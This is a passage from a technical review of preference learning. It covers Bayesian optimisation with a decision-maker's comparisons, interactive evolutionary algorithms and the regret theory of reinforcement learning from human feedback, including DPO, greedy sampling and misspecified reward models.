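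Lin and colleagues use separate models for the outcomes and for the preferences, and alternate between experiments and questions:

1. Run a batch of experiments and fit a Gaussian process to the outcomes f.
2. Show the decision-maker pairs of outcome lists, one pair at a time, and update a second Gaussian process, for the utility function g, after each answer.
3. Choose the next batch by its expected improvement in g(f(x)), averaged over the uncertainty in both models.
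4. Repeat, then let the decision-maker pick a favourite from all the tested designs.

At an internet company, the first step might be a batch of A/B tests and the second a short session with a data scientist. The pairs the data scientist compares can be hypothetical, so the session doesn't have to wait for more tests. They can also be far apart, unlike the pairs in comparison-based descent.

The model of answers is close to Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The chance that the decision-maker prefers outcomes y₁ to y₂ is Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ sets the amount of noise.

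### Which pair to show

The value of a question about y₁ and y₂ is

V(y₁, y₂) = E[highest expected utility after the answer] − highest expected utility now.

This is the calculation that gave 2 in the example. It is slow in general, because the optimiser has to find the best design again for each possible answer to each possible question. Lin and colleagues proved that if answers are free of error, it can maximise a simpler quantity instead, the expected utility of the best option:

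EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}].

For the pair (10, 0) and (7, 7), the better option is worth 9 or 7, so EUBO is 8. For (10, 0) and (0, 10), the better option is always worth 9, so EUBO is 9 and the rule picks this pair. Comparing them also reveals the weight, so this question is worth 2 as well.

The rule finds a best question when answers are error-free. The optimiser could then offer whichever option the decision-maker chose, which is worth EUBO on average, so asking a question yields at least its EUBO. For any question, asking the decision-maker to choose between the offers the optimiser would make after each answer does at least as well, because the decision-maker always picks the better one. For the question about (10, 0) and (7, 7), those offers are (10, 0) after a yes and (0, 10) after a no. So there is always a best question that compares two possible final offers, and maximising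 EUBO finds it.

With noisy answers, the question that maximises EUBO is worth at most 0.43λ less than the best question would be with error-free answers. In the example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) differ by 8 in value, so with λ = 1 the decision-maker almost never picks the worse one. If the weight is 0.9, (10, 0) and (7, 7) differ by only 2, and the decision-maker picks the worse one about 8% of the time, which lowers the expected result from 9 to 8.7.

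All this assumes that the achievable outcomes are known. Given only that each outcome lies between 0 and 10, EUBO tends to select pairs that include (10, 10). No design can achieve that, and the answer would be useless because everyone prefers (10, 10). Lin and colleagues therefore draw one plausible version of f from the outcome model before each question, and consider only outcomes achievable under that version. An exact calculation that also took the next experiment into account would take several minutes per question, which is too slow for a live session.

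They tested the loop on four simulated problems with three to nine outcomes, including vehicle safety and the design of a car cab. A simulated decision-maker picked the worse option 10% of the time. With four batches of experiments and three sessions of 25 questions, the EUBO rule found better designs than every alternative except an optimiser given the utility function from the start. Applying EUBO to the full range of each outcome gave worse results, because some questions were then about outcomes that no design could achieve.

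Asking all 75 questions in one session after the first batch made no statistically significant difference to the EUBO rule's performance. This is encouraging when the decision-maker is available only once, though 30 runs per method could have missed a small loss. A real person might also tire or change their mind before the 75th question.

### Averaging over plausible utilities

The rule for choosing experiments extends work by Astudillo and Frazier. They were responding to a simpler method that fits a single best estimate of the utility function and treats it as correct.

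Suppose (7, 7) is the only design tested, and the optimiser can predict the outcomes of the other two accurately. Its best estimate of the weight is 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Under that weight, the other two designs are worth 5 each, so neither has any expected improvement and the search stops at 7.

Astudillo and Frazier instead define expected improvement under utility uncertainty as

EI-UU(x) = E[max{0, U(f(x); θ) − best tested value under θ}].

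Here θ stands for the unknown preferences (the weight, in the example) and U(·; θ) for the utility function they imply. If the weight is 0.9, testing (10, 0) improves on (7, 7) by 2. If the weight is 0.1, testing it brings no improvement. The average improvement is 1, so the design is worth testing. The same is true of (0, 10), even after the optimiser has tested (10, 0). After these two experiments, the decision-maker can choose among all three designs and picks one worth 9.

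The only question this search needed was the decision-maker's choice from the menu at the end. Asking about the weight first would have made one of the two experiments unnecessary. Questions can therefore replace some experiments, and vice versa, so an optimiser should ask more questions if experiments are expensive.

Astudillo and Frazier tested the rule on three mathematical test functions and on two simulations that were more realistic. In one simulation, the optimiser tuned a trading strategy for an investor with an unknown tolerance for risk. In the other, it placed three ambulance bases for someone with unknown preferences over response times. Before each experiment, a simulated decision-maker compared, without error, two designs chosen at random from those already tested. On all five problems, the rule did much better than random testing and better than ParEGO, a standard method for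 mapping the Pareto frontier.

The decision-maker's answers improved the results on every problem except the ambulance one. There, a small group of base locations suited a wide range of preferences, so the answers made little difference to the best choice, as with the (9.5, 9.5) design.

None of the competitors optimised a single best estimate of the utility function, which is the method the paper criticises, so the results don't show how much the averaging contributed. The test was also favourable because the simulated decision-maker's utility function always belonged to the family that the optimiser assumed. Lin and colleagues later removed that assumption by modelling g with a Gaussian process, which can take almost any smooth shape.

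### Building in that more is better

With few answers, a Gaussian process can be too flexible and may predict that a safer car is worth less than an otherwise identical one. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) replaced the Gaussian process with a model in which improving an outcome should never lower the predicted value.

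Their model is a set of eight small neural networks. They make every connection weight positive, so a higher input tends to raise the output. This holds only approximately, because the activation function, Swish, dips slightly for negative inputs. Each network learns from comparisons and is penalised when it doesn't score the preferred option higher by a large enough margin. The eight networks start from different random weights, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. Because comparisons don't fix the scale of the values, the method rescales the networks before combining them.

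Wang and colleagues also changed what the decision-maker sees, showing only outcomes from designs that the optimiser has tested, because a person who chooses a hypothetical car may be disappointed to learn that nobody can build it. Their simulated decision-maker makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Each method was run 20 times on six problems, with one experiment and one question per round. The ensemble had lower regret than the Gaussian process on all six. When the true utility function was linear, a linear model did slightly better than the ensemble. Restricting the questions to tested outcomes avoids disappointment, but it made the Gaussian process worse. Even without that restriction, the Gaussian process still had higher regret than the ensemble.

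They then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Regret rose without the positive weights, though the ensemble still beat the Gaussian process. Regret also rose when they used one network instead of eight. A single network is a point estimate that the optimiser treats as correct, so this test compares using a point estimate with averaging. Astudillo and Frazier's experiments lack that comparison, and here it favours averaging.

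The assumption that more is better doesn't hold for every outcome. Lin and colleagues mention materials that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and drugs whose concentration in the blood should be close to a target. A monotonic model can't represent such preferences directly. If the target is known, the model can use closeness to it instead of the raw measurement. If only the decision-maker knows the target, a more flexible model is safer.

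### Whether the decision-maker speeds up the search

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each experiment is slow or expensive. When a computer can evaluate thousands of designs, engineers often use an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps a population of designs, makes random changes to them, and discards the worst. Many versions now use the decision-maker's judgements to guide the search. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (Li, Lai and Yao, 2022) describes a typical loop. Every few generations, the decision-maker compares some of the current designs, and a neural network learns from the answers which designs to favour. The aim is to find the preferred design sooner than by searching the whole Pareto frontier.

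In *Towards Running Time Analysis of Interactive Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Lu, Bian and Qian (2023) studied when that hope is justified by comparing two algorithms. NSGA-II, a widely used method, first keeps the designs that no other design beats on every outcome. If there are too many of these, it keeps the most spread out. R-NSGA-II differs only in this last step, where it keeps the designs whose outcomes are closest to a target set by the decision-maker. They defined running time as the expected number of designs an algorithm evaluates before it finds one that hits the target exactly.

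In the first test problem, OneMinMax, a design is a string of n bits, and its two outcomes are the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every string is on the Pareto frontier, because adding a one always removes a zero. The target can be any split, such as 30 zeros and 20 ones.

If the closest string in the population is i steps from the target, a random change brings it one step closer with probability at least i/(en), where e is about 2.72. The expected number of generations is therefore at most en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is of order n log n. Each generation requires N evaluations, where N is the population size.

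This argument works for either algorithm only if it never loses its closest string. R-NSGA-II always keeps that string, even with a population of one. NSGA-II does not favour it, so the proof requires a population of at least 4(n + 1), or 204 strings for 50 bits, to ensure that no split disappears.

The second problem, OneJumpZeroJump, is similar, but strings that are almost all ones score badly, which leaves a gap just before the target, the string of all ones. To cross the gap, the algorithm has to change the last k zeros to ones in a single step, which has a probability of about 1/nᵏ. R-NSGA-II gathers its whole population at the edge of the gap, so every new string is an attempt to cross it. NSGA-II spreads its population along the frontier, so only a few of its new strings are attempts.

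| Problem | NSGA-II | R-NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|
| OneMinMax | At most order N n log n, with N ≥ 4(n + 1) | At most order N n log n, for any N |
| OneJumpZeroJump | At most order N nᵏ, with N ≥ 4(n − 2k + 3) | At most order nᵏ, with small N |
| OneMinMax* | At most order N n log n, with N ≥ 4(n + 1) | At least order n^(n/4), for any polynomial N |

(The paper states the nᵏ bound for very large populations too. But its proof counts the early stages in generations, each of which costs N evaluations, so it supports the claim only for small populations.)

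The first two rows compare upper limits, which on their own can't prove that one algorithm is faster. Lu and colleagues therefore ran both algorithms 1,000 times at each problem size, from 10 to 50 bits. R-NSGA-II was clearly faster on both problems. On OneMinMax it was faster even with the same population size as NSGA-II, so the target also helped directly.

### The trap

The third problem, OneMinMax*, changes a single outcome. The string of all zeros scores (−n, 2n) instead of (n, 0), and this new score is the decision-maker's target. With ten bits, the target is (−10, 20). A string with a single one scores (9, 1), about 27 units from the target, while the string of all ones scores (0, 10), about 14 units away.

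R-NSGA-II therefore favours strings with more ones, although the target string has none. In a typical starting population, every string has at least n/4 ones, and selection only adds more. The only way to reach the target is to change all the ones to zeros in a single step, which has a probability of at most 1/n^(n/4). With 50 bits, that is less than one in 10²¹. NSGA-II, which doesn't use the target, spreads along the frontier until it holds a string with a single one, and can then reach the target by changing that one bit.

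The target was achievable and described exactly what the decision-maker wanted. The search failed because it assumed that similar outcomes come from similar designs, and discarded the designs close to the right one. Lu and colleagues advise against relying solely on the decision-maker's preferences and suggest keeping some diversity in the population.

OneMinMax* is an artificial problem, but R-NSGA-II was also much slower than NSGA-II, with the same population size, on NK-landscapes, a standard family of rugged problems in which each bit's contribution depends on several others. This comparison used only one random problem and one target for each of five sizes, so it shows that the trap can occur elsewhere but not how often.

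The analysis also leaves out learning, since the decision-maker names a perfect target at the start and never answers a question. In practice, people may not know what is achievable, and an approximate target would add its own errors. However, the running times measure only the time to reach the target exactly, and a decision-maker might be happy with a design close to it.

### Linear and non-linear utilities

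Earlier theory studied simpler algorithms that do ask questions. They keep one design, change it at random, and ask the decision-maker to choose whenever neither version is at least as good as the other on every outcome. Brockhoff, López-Ibáñez and colleagues (2012), in *Runtime analysis of simple interactive evolutionary biobjective optimization algorithms*, bounded the number of evaluations and questions for two such algorithms on problems with two outcomes. According to Lu and colleagues, the paper's main finding is that these algorithms can perform dramatically worse when the utility function is non-linear.

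Suppose, for example, that a string has ten bits and its true value is the larger of the number of zeros and 1.1 times the number of ones. The best string is all ones, worth 11. If the search starts from a string with six zeros and four ones, the starting value is 6. Changing a one to a zero raises the value to 7, while changing a zero to a one lowers it to 5.5, so the decision-maker's honest answers lead the search to all zeros, worth 10. From there, only changing all ten bits at once improves the value. With a linear utility function, each additional one either always helps or always hurts, so single changes lead to the best string.

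Neumann and Nguyen extended this work to the knapsack problem in *On the Impact of Utility Functions in Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2014). The aim in this problem is to choose items with a high total profit and a low total weight. Lu and colleagues report that when the utility function is linear, the interactive algorithms perform exactly as well as ordinary ones that maximise the weighted sum directly. In this case, the decision-maker's answers fully replace the missing formula, but they don't make the problem any easier than having the formula would.

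The decision-maker may still have to answer too many questions. On OneMinMax with 50 bits, the bound above allows about 600 rounds for a one-string search, and the decision-maker would have to answer a question in every round that changes the balance of zeros and ones. A learned model of the utility function avoids this by predicting most of the answers.

Learned models also have difficulty with realistic preferences. *Realistic utility functions prove difficult for state of the art* (2021) tested two interactive evolutionary algorithms on a simulated decision-maker with an S-shaped utility function, as in some behavioural economics models. On standard problems with two or three outcomes, neither algorithm consistently found the most preferred designs.

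### A preference model that people can read

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree that divides the possible outcomes into boxes and ranks them. The decision-maker can read the tree and check whether it makes sense.

The tree learns from comparisons by finding thresholds that separate preferred options from rejected ones. Suppose three designs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on some outcome. The decision-maker prefers the 0.4 design to both others, and the 0.2 design to the 0.8 one. A threshold at 0.6 separates two of the three pairs, with the preferred design below it both times, so it scores 2/3. A threshold at 0.3 also separates two pairs, but the preferred design is above it once and below it once, so it scores 0. The tree therefore splits at 0.6 first, then at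 0.3 to separate the remaining pair, and the best box runs from 0.3 to 0.6. The method chooses further questions using a version of the EUBO rule with an added term that rewards questions likely to refine the best box.

The search runs hundreds of generations of plain NSGA-II, or its successor NSGA-III if there are more than two outcomes, before the decision-maker answers any questions. From then on, it keeps designs on the frontier first, then designs in highly ranked boxes, and then designs that are spread out. A separate archive holds a sample of the whole frontier, which helps if the decision-maker's preferences change during the search. This approach is close to what Lu and colleagues recommend, since the preferences don't narrow the search until it has covered most of the frontier.

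Quadt and colleagues compared the tree with a Gaussian process method and with DT-EMOA, an earlier method that applies a decision tree to the differences between designs. For each problem, they simulated 50 decision-makers, who each answered four rounds of questions. The number of questions in each round equalled the number of outcomes. The table shows the typical change relative to plain NSGA, which asks no questions. Scores are losses, so a negative change is an improvement.

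| Method | Average design, 4 outcomes | Best design, 4 outcomes | Average design, 5 outcomes | Best design, 5 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tree | −41% | +7% | −34% | +22% |
| Gaussian process | −48% | +76% | −53% | +109% |
| DT-EMOA | −43% | +131% | −43% | +184% |

All three methods improved the average design in the final population but made the best one worse. The learned preferences are slightly wrong, so a search that concentrates on the predicted favourites can miss the true one. The new tree worsened the best design least because it keeps a wider range of designs. It was better than the Gaussian process at finding the best design when there were three or more outcomes, but with two there was mostly no significant difference.

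The table somewhat understates the benefit of the interactive methods. Plain NSGA ends with up to 96 designs for four outcomes and 128 for five, and the table scores it by the best of them. A real decision-maker would still have to find that design. Asking questions during the search mainly saves this effort, but it can lose the best design.

A case study on car design shows how the tree can be misread. The three outcomes were weight, deceleration in a crash and intrusion into the passenger compartment, with lower being better for each. After 12 answers from a simulated decision-maker, the tree's best box contained cars with low intrusion, low deceleration and a weight of *at least* 1,676 kg. The decision-maker preferred lighter cars, other things being equal, but heavier designs on the frontier tended to be safer, so the tree learned to use high weight as an indicator of safety.

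This does little harm as long as the designs stay the same. But if engineers found a lighter material that was just as safe, the rule would place the improved car in a worse box. Requiring the model to count every improvement in a design's favour would prevent this. The networks of Wang and colleagues approximately meet this requirement, and Quadt and colleagues suggest adding such a requirement to the tree.

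## Reward learning from human feedback and its guarantees

Developers of chat assistants face the trip planner's problem on a much larger scale. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the same loop to train a language model on people's choices between pairs of replies. The annotators who compare replies are the decision-maker, the reward model fitted to their choices is the proxy, and the language model is the policy that training optimises.

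### From comparisons to a policy

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example replies that people wrote. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model r to their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref.

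The second stage normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model and uses *maximum likelihood*, which picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means maximising

Σ ln σ(r(x, a₊) − r(x, a₋)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, x is the prompt, a₊ the preferred response and a₋ the rejected one.

The third stage maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

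the average reward minus a penalty whose strength is β. For any reward function, exactly one policy does this:

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take a prompt with three possible responses worth 1, 0 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each a third of the time. With β = 0.5, the weights are e², 1 and 1, so the best policy gives the first response 79% of the time and each of the others 11%.

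For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so training can only approach this policy through many small updates. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, a) = β ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the annotators' choices. This method still uses a proxy, which is encoded in the policy's own probabilities.

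### A good fit and a bad policy

Suppose the reward model can give the three responses any score from 0 to 5. Annotators have compared the first response with the second a thousand times, but the third with the second only once. The second and third are equally good, so the third had an even chance of winning that comparison, and it won. The likelihood is highest when the third response scores as far above the second as the range allows, so the fitted rewards for the first, second and third responses are 1, 0 and 5.

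This reward model accurately predicts how often the first response beats the second, and that pair makes up 99.9% of the data. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the third response, which loses one point of true reward. Even with a KL penalty at β = 0.5, the policy gives the third response more than 99.9% of the time.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this problem for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They showed that the maximum-likelihood reward converges to the true one, but that a policy trained on it can still fail if the data cover too little. Their remedy is *pessimism*, which judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that is still plausible given the answers:

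maximise over π: the minimum, over plausible r, of the value of π under r.

One comparison is compatible with almost any score for the third response, including 0, so a pessimistic learner chooses the first. If the third response were worth 5, this choice would forgo 4 points. A pessimistic learner can't find good responses that the data don't cover, but the policy it learns is nearly as good as any policy whose responses are covered.

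Pessimism is hard to compute for large models, because the learner has to search over plausible reward functions as well as policies. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that the KL penalty can make it unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward function gives each response at most e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy, and at least e^(−1/β) times as often. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate policy to within that factor. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit comes within ε of the best value of J, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

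(6/β) × e^(1 + 2/β) × C × ln(N/δ) / ε.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, over all pairs of responses, between how often the reference policy would produce the pair and how often the data contain it, treating the two positions as independent. If the reference policy gives a response a third of the time, but that response fills one position in only one comparison per thousand, it contributes a factor of 333.

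With perfect coverage (C = 1), a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound requires about 119,000 comparisons at β = 1, 1.8 million at β = 0.5 and 78 trillion at β = 0.1. Halving ε only doubles the number of comparisons, whereas in standard problems without the penalty the number quadruples.

### What fresh answers change

Li and Yan wrote in 2025 that most RLHF implementations collected their comparisons once, from fixed policies. In *online* RLHF, annotators instead judge the current policy's responses after each update.

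This quickly corrects overestimates. Suppose annotators compare responses from the misled policy above with responses from the reference policy. About a third of the comparisons will pair the overrated third response with the first, and annotators will prefer the first in 73% of those. After a few dozen answers, the third response's score will have fallen well below 5.

Underestimates can last much longer, because a policy rarely gives a response with a low score, so annotators rarely see it. Annotators also rarely see a good response if the reference policy almost never gives it. Suppose one response is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, but the reference policy gives the good one only once in 22,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, the best policy would give it half the time. Annotators who judge only what the current policy produces would need about 22,000 responses to see it once.

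Two groups proposed ways to look for such responses deliberately. Wu and colleagues credit Xiong and colleagues (2023) with the first provably efficient algorithm for the KL-regularised objective. It takes one response from the current best policy and the other from a policy chosen to make the difference in their rewards as uncertain as possible. Xie and colleagues (2024) showed that sampling only from the current policy can take a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, and proposed XPO. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. This shifts probability towards responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

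Both methods are forms of *optimism*, which favours options that might turn out to be good. Optimism is risky with a fixed dataset, because no further answers can correct a mistake. When the learner can collect new answers, a mistake leads to a few poor responses but also provides information.

### Why regret can be so low

In this literature, regret is usually the shortfall in J, the regularised objective, rather than in reward alone. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, writes it as

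regret = β × KL(π̂‖π*),

where π̂ is the best policy under the estimated reward and π* the best policy under the true one.

Consider again the responses worth 1, 0 and 0, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5. If the reward model overrates the second response by 0.5, the weights are e², e and 1, and the policy gives the second response 24% of the time instead of 11%. The formula gives a regret of 0.038. The table adds two other sizes of error, along with the loss in average true reward:

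| Overrating of the second response | Regret in J | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.319 |

Halving the error from 0.5 to 0.25 divides the regret by five but the loss of true reward by only 2.4, because regret also includes the KL penalty. With an error of 0.5, the policy gets 0.122 less true reward than π*, but it stays closer to the reference policy, which lowers its penalty by 0.083. These effects nearly cancel because J is flat around its maximum, so a small move away from π* barely changes J.

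For small errors, regret is roughly proportional to the squared error in the estimated reward. After t answers, a typical estimate has an error of order 1/√t, so its squared error is of order 1/t. Over T rounds, the sum of 1/t grows like ln T (about 10 for 10,000 rounds), while the sum of 1/√t grows like √T (about 199). Logarithmic regret therefore doesn't contradict the √T lower bounds for learning from noisy ratings, which concern reward without a penalty.

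### Greedy sampling

Zhao and colleagues first proved logarithmic regret for this objective in 2025, for a learner that observes noisy rewards and adds a bonus for uncertain responses. Wu and colleagues then showed that the bonus isn't needed, and that comparisons are enough. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
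2. Ask an annotator which response is better.
3. Refit the reward model to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Adopt the policy that maximises J under the new reward model.

This is *greedy sampling*, because the learner acts on its current best estimate without adjusting it. In problems without a KL penalty, a greedy learner can settle on a bad option after an unlucky start and never try the best one again. Here the penalty keeps the policy random. With β = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least e⁻², or about 14%, of its reference probability, so annotators still see responses that the learner underrates.

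Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T rounds is at most of order

e^(1/β) × d × ln(NT/δ).

The *eluder dimension* d measures, roughly, how many times a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still predict a new one badly. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features, but it can be very large for richer models.

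In small simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, regret grew at a similar rate for greedy sampling and the optimistic methods, and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. But greedy sampling doesn't require calculating how uncertain each response is, which is often the hardest part of an optimistic method.

### The refinement of September 2026

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. For the same algorithm with Bradley–Terry comparisons, they proved a bound of order

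(1/β) × e^(2/β) × ln T × ln(NT/δ).

Their proof is easiest to follow for a learner that observes rewards, where the bound has the same order:

1. The regret in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the estimated reward. The mean is over responses from a policy that lies between the learner's policy and the best one.
2. The reward model fits the past well. Adding up its mean squared errors under all t − 1 earlier policies gives at most 72 ln(2NT³/δ). Any two candidate policies give a response with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so the error in step 1 is at most e^(2/β) times the average past error. That makes it at most 72 e^(2/β) ln(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
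3. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives at most 1 + ln T.

The eluder dimension disappears because of step 2. In the trip planner's worst case, every round depended on a feature that had never come up before. Here the prompts come from a fixed distribution and every earlier policy gave every response some probability, so the data from earlier rounds are always a reasonable sample of what comes up later.

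The drawback of greedy sampling is the factor e^(2/β) in its bound. An optimistic learner has a bound of order d/β, without that factor, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee only if e^(2/β) ln T is smaller than d. Over 10,000 rounds, d must exceed about 70 at β = 1, about 500 at β = 0.5 and over 4 billion at β = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, in which the learner observed rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic method had lower regret once the penalty was weak enough. The simulation supports the general pattern, but not the size of the bound. With the constants in the proof, the limit on the squared error stays above 1 for all 5,000 rounds at every penalty tested, even though an error in a reward between 0 and 1 can't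 exceed 1.

### Recovering the policy and finding the best response

If the reward model scores the second of the three responses 0.5 too high, regret in J is 0.038, but the first response still has the highest score. A system that used the reward model only to pick the top response would lose nothing. Kang calls this loss *temperature-zero regret*, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response the reward model ranks first.

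The two kinds of regret shrink at very different rates:

| | Regret in J | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Total over T rounds of fresh answers | Order ln T | Bounded, however large T is |
| After n comparisons in a fixed dataset | Order 1/n | Order e^(−cn), for some constant c |
| Comparisons needed to reach ε | Order 1/ε | Order ln(1/ε) |

The learner has to estimate every reward ever more precisely to recover the whole policy, but it only has to rank the best response first to find it. Kang assumes that the true best response beats every alternative by some minimum margin. Once the errors are below half that margin, the best response must rank first, and the chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of answers.

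The proof requires the margin to hold under every reward function the learner might fit, as well as under the true one. This is very restrictive, because a learner that can move gradually from a reward function favouring one response to one favouring another must pass through a tie, where the margin is zero. A reward model with continuously adjustable weights therefore meets the condition only if all its settings agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem suits a list of clearly distinct candidate reward functions better than a neural network.

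Kang's simulations suggest the result holds more widely. They used six responses and a reward model with continuous weights, which violates the condition. The true reward still had a margin of at least 0.27 on every prompt. Over 50 runs at each of three penalty strengths, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100. With a fixed dataset of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than one proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). Kang tried 47 random problems before finding one with a large enough margin, so problems with near-ties may take longer.

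Both columns of the table assume that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right. If none is right, picking the top-scoring response from a huge set of texts risks overoptimisation.

### The cost of a weak penalty

Even a policy with zero regret in J gives up some true reward. In the three-response example, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives a worthless response 21% of the time, and no amount of feedback changes that. A weaker penalty reduces this loss but increases the factor in the greedy bound:

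| β | How often the best policy gives the best response | True reward given up | e^(2/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.21 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 98.7% | 0.013 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 490 million |

Li and Yan report that the best value of β for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, was around 0.01 to 0.02. Even for rewards confined to a range of 1, e^(2/β) is then at least e¹⁰⁰, which has 44 digits. A wider range makes it larger, because it depends on the range divided by β. The proof of logarithmic regret therefore can't explain why such training works in practice.

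Optimistic methods can also have exponential constants. Li and Yan proved this for VPO, a method that compares two responses from the current policy and favours reward functions that predict a large improvement over a fixed baseline policy. Their example has the same three responses, worth 1, 0 and 0, and a baseline that mostly gives the first. With probability 4/9, the first comparison is between worthless responses. The data then allow the reward model to score the good response at 0 and a worthless one at the maximum. VPO selects these scores because a low score for the baseline's usual response increases the predicted improvement. The next policy almost never gives the good response, so annotators rarely see it.

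If scores can range from 0 to 5 and β is 0.5, VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point below the best value of J for the 11,000 rounds after the first.

Comparing each new response with one from the reference policy fixes the problem in this example but fails in another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible response. Two much better responses will both beat it almost every time, so we can't tell from the answers which is better. Greedy sampling collects comparisons the same way, but Li and Yan proved the failure only for an optimistic method.

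Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and uses the current policy as the baseline for the next update. The opponent improves along with the policy, so the comparisons stay informative. The total regret is of order

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by factors that are only polynomial in the number of responses and the range of rewards. This also assumes that the reference policy doesn't strongly favour responses that people clearly dislike. The exponent is 0.6 at β = 0.5 and close to 0.5 for very small β. At β = 0.05, the factor e^(2/β) is so large that the greedy bound becomes the lower one only after about 10³⁴ rounds, leaving out all other factors.

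The analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so this bound, like the greedy bound, is unusable for language models.

Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding exponential constants requires a slower rate in T. Later results by Wang and colleagues are partial evidence against this. Their optimistic method for Bradley–Terry comparisons has a bound of order d/β, up to logarithmic factors, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. But they fix the range of rewards at 1, so an exponential dependence on that range may still be unavoidable.

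### A true reward outside the model class

All the guarantees so far assume *realisability*, meaning that one of the candidate reward functions is the true one. A real reward model only approximates the true reward function. For example, it might be unable to represent how a reply's tone should depend on the user's mood.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measured the effect of this mismatch. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate reward function. Their optimistic algorithm has a total regret of order

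(1/β) × [d × ln(NT/δ) + T × ζ²].

The first term is the usual logarithmic regret. The second grows in proportion to T, so average regret levels off at order ζ²/β instead of falling to zero. Missing features had the same effect on the trip planner, where more answers of the same kind didn't help.

Because the mismatch ζ is squared, small mismatches add little. Leaving out constants, ζ = 0.1 adds 0.02 per round at β = 0.5, and halving ζ reduces this to 0.005. But with a weak penalty of β = 0.02, ζ = 0.1 adds 0.5 per round, half the range of the reward, because a weaker penalty lets the policy follow the reward model's errors further.

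Hong and colleagues proved this for a learner that observes noisy rewards and knows ζ in advance. If ζ is unknown, they suggest running the algorithm with several guesses, and they leave comparisons to future work. For language models, the definition of ζ may be a bigger obstacle. A reward model can be accurate on nearly all sensible replies but very wrong on one strange string of characters, and that string alone determines ζ. An error measure that covered only the responses a policy is likely to give would be more informative, and Hong and colleagues suggest this for further research.

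### Preferences that no reward can describe

Sometimes no reward function can fit the answers, so a different choice of candidates would not help. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair.

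An alternative is to model the preference probabilities directly and look for a policy that no other policy can beat. Two policies play a game in which the first tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

P(π₁ beats π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref).

At the game's *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. With the three groups and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. It wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with C.

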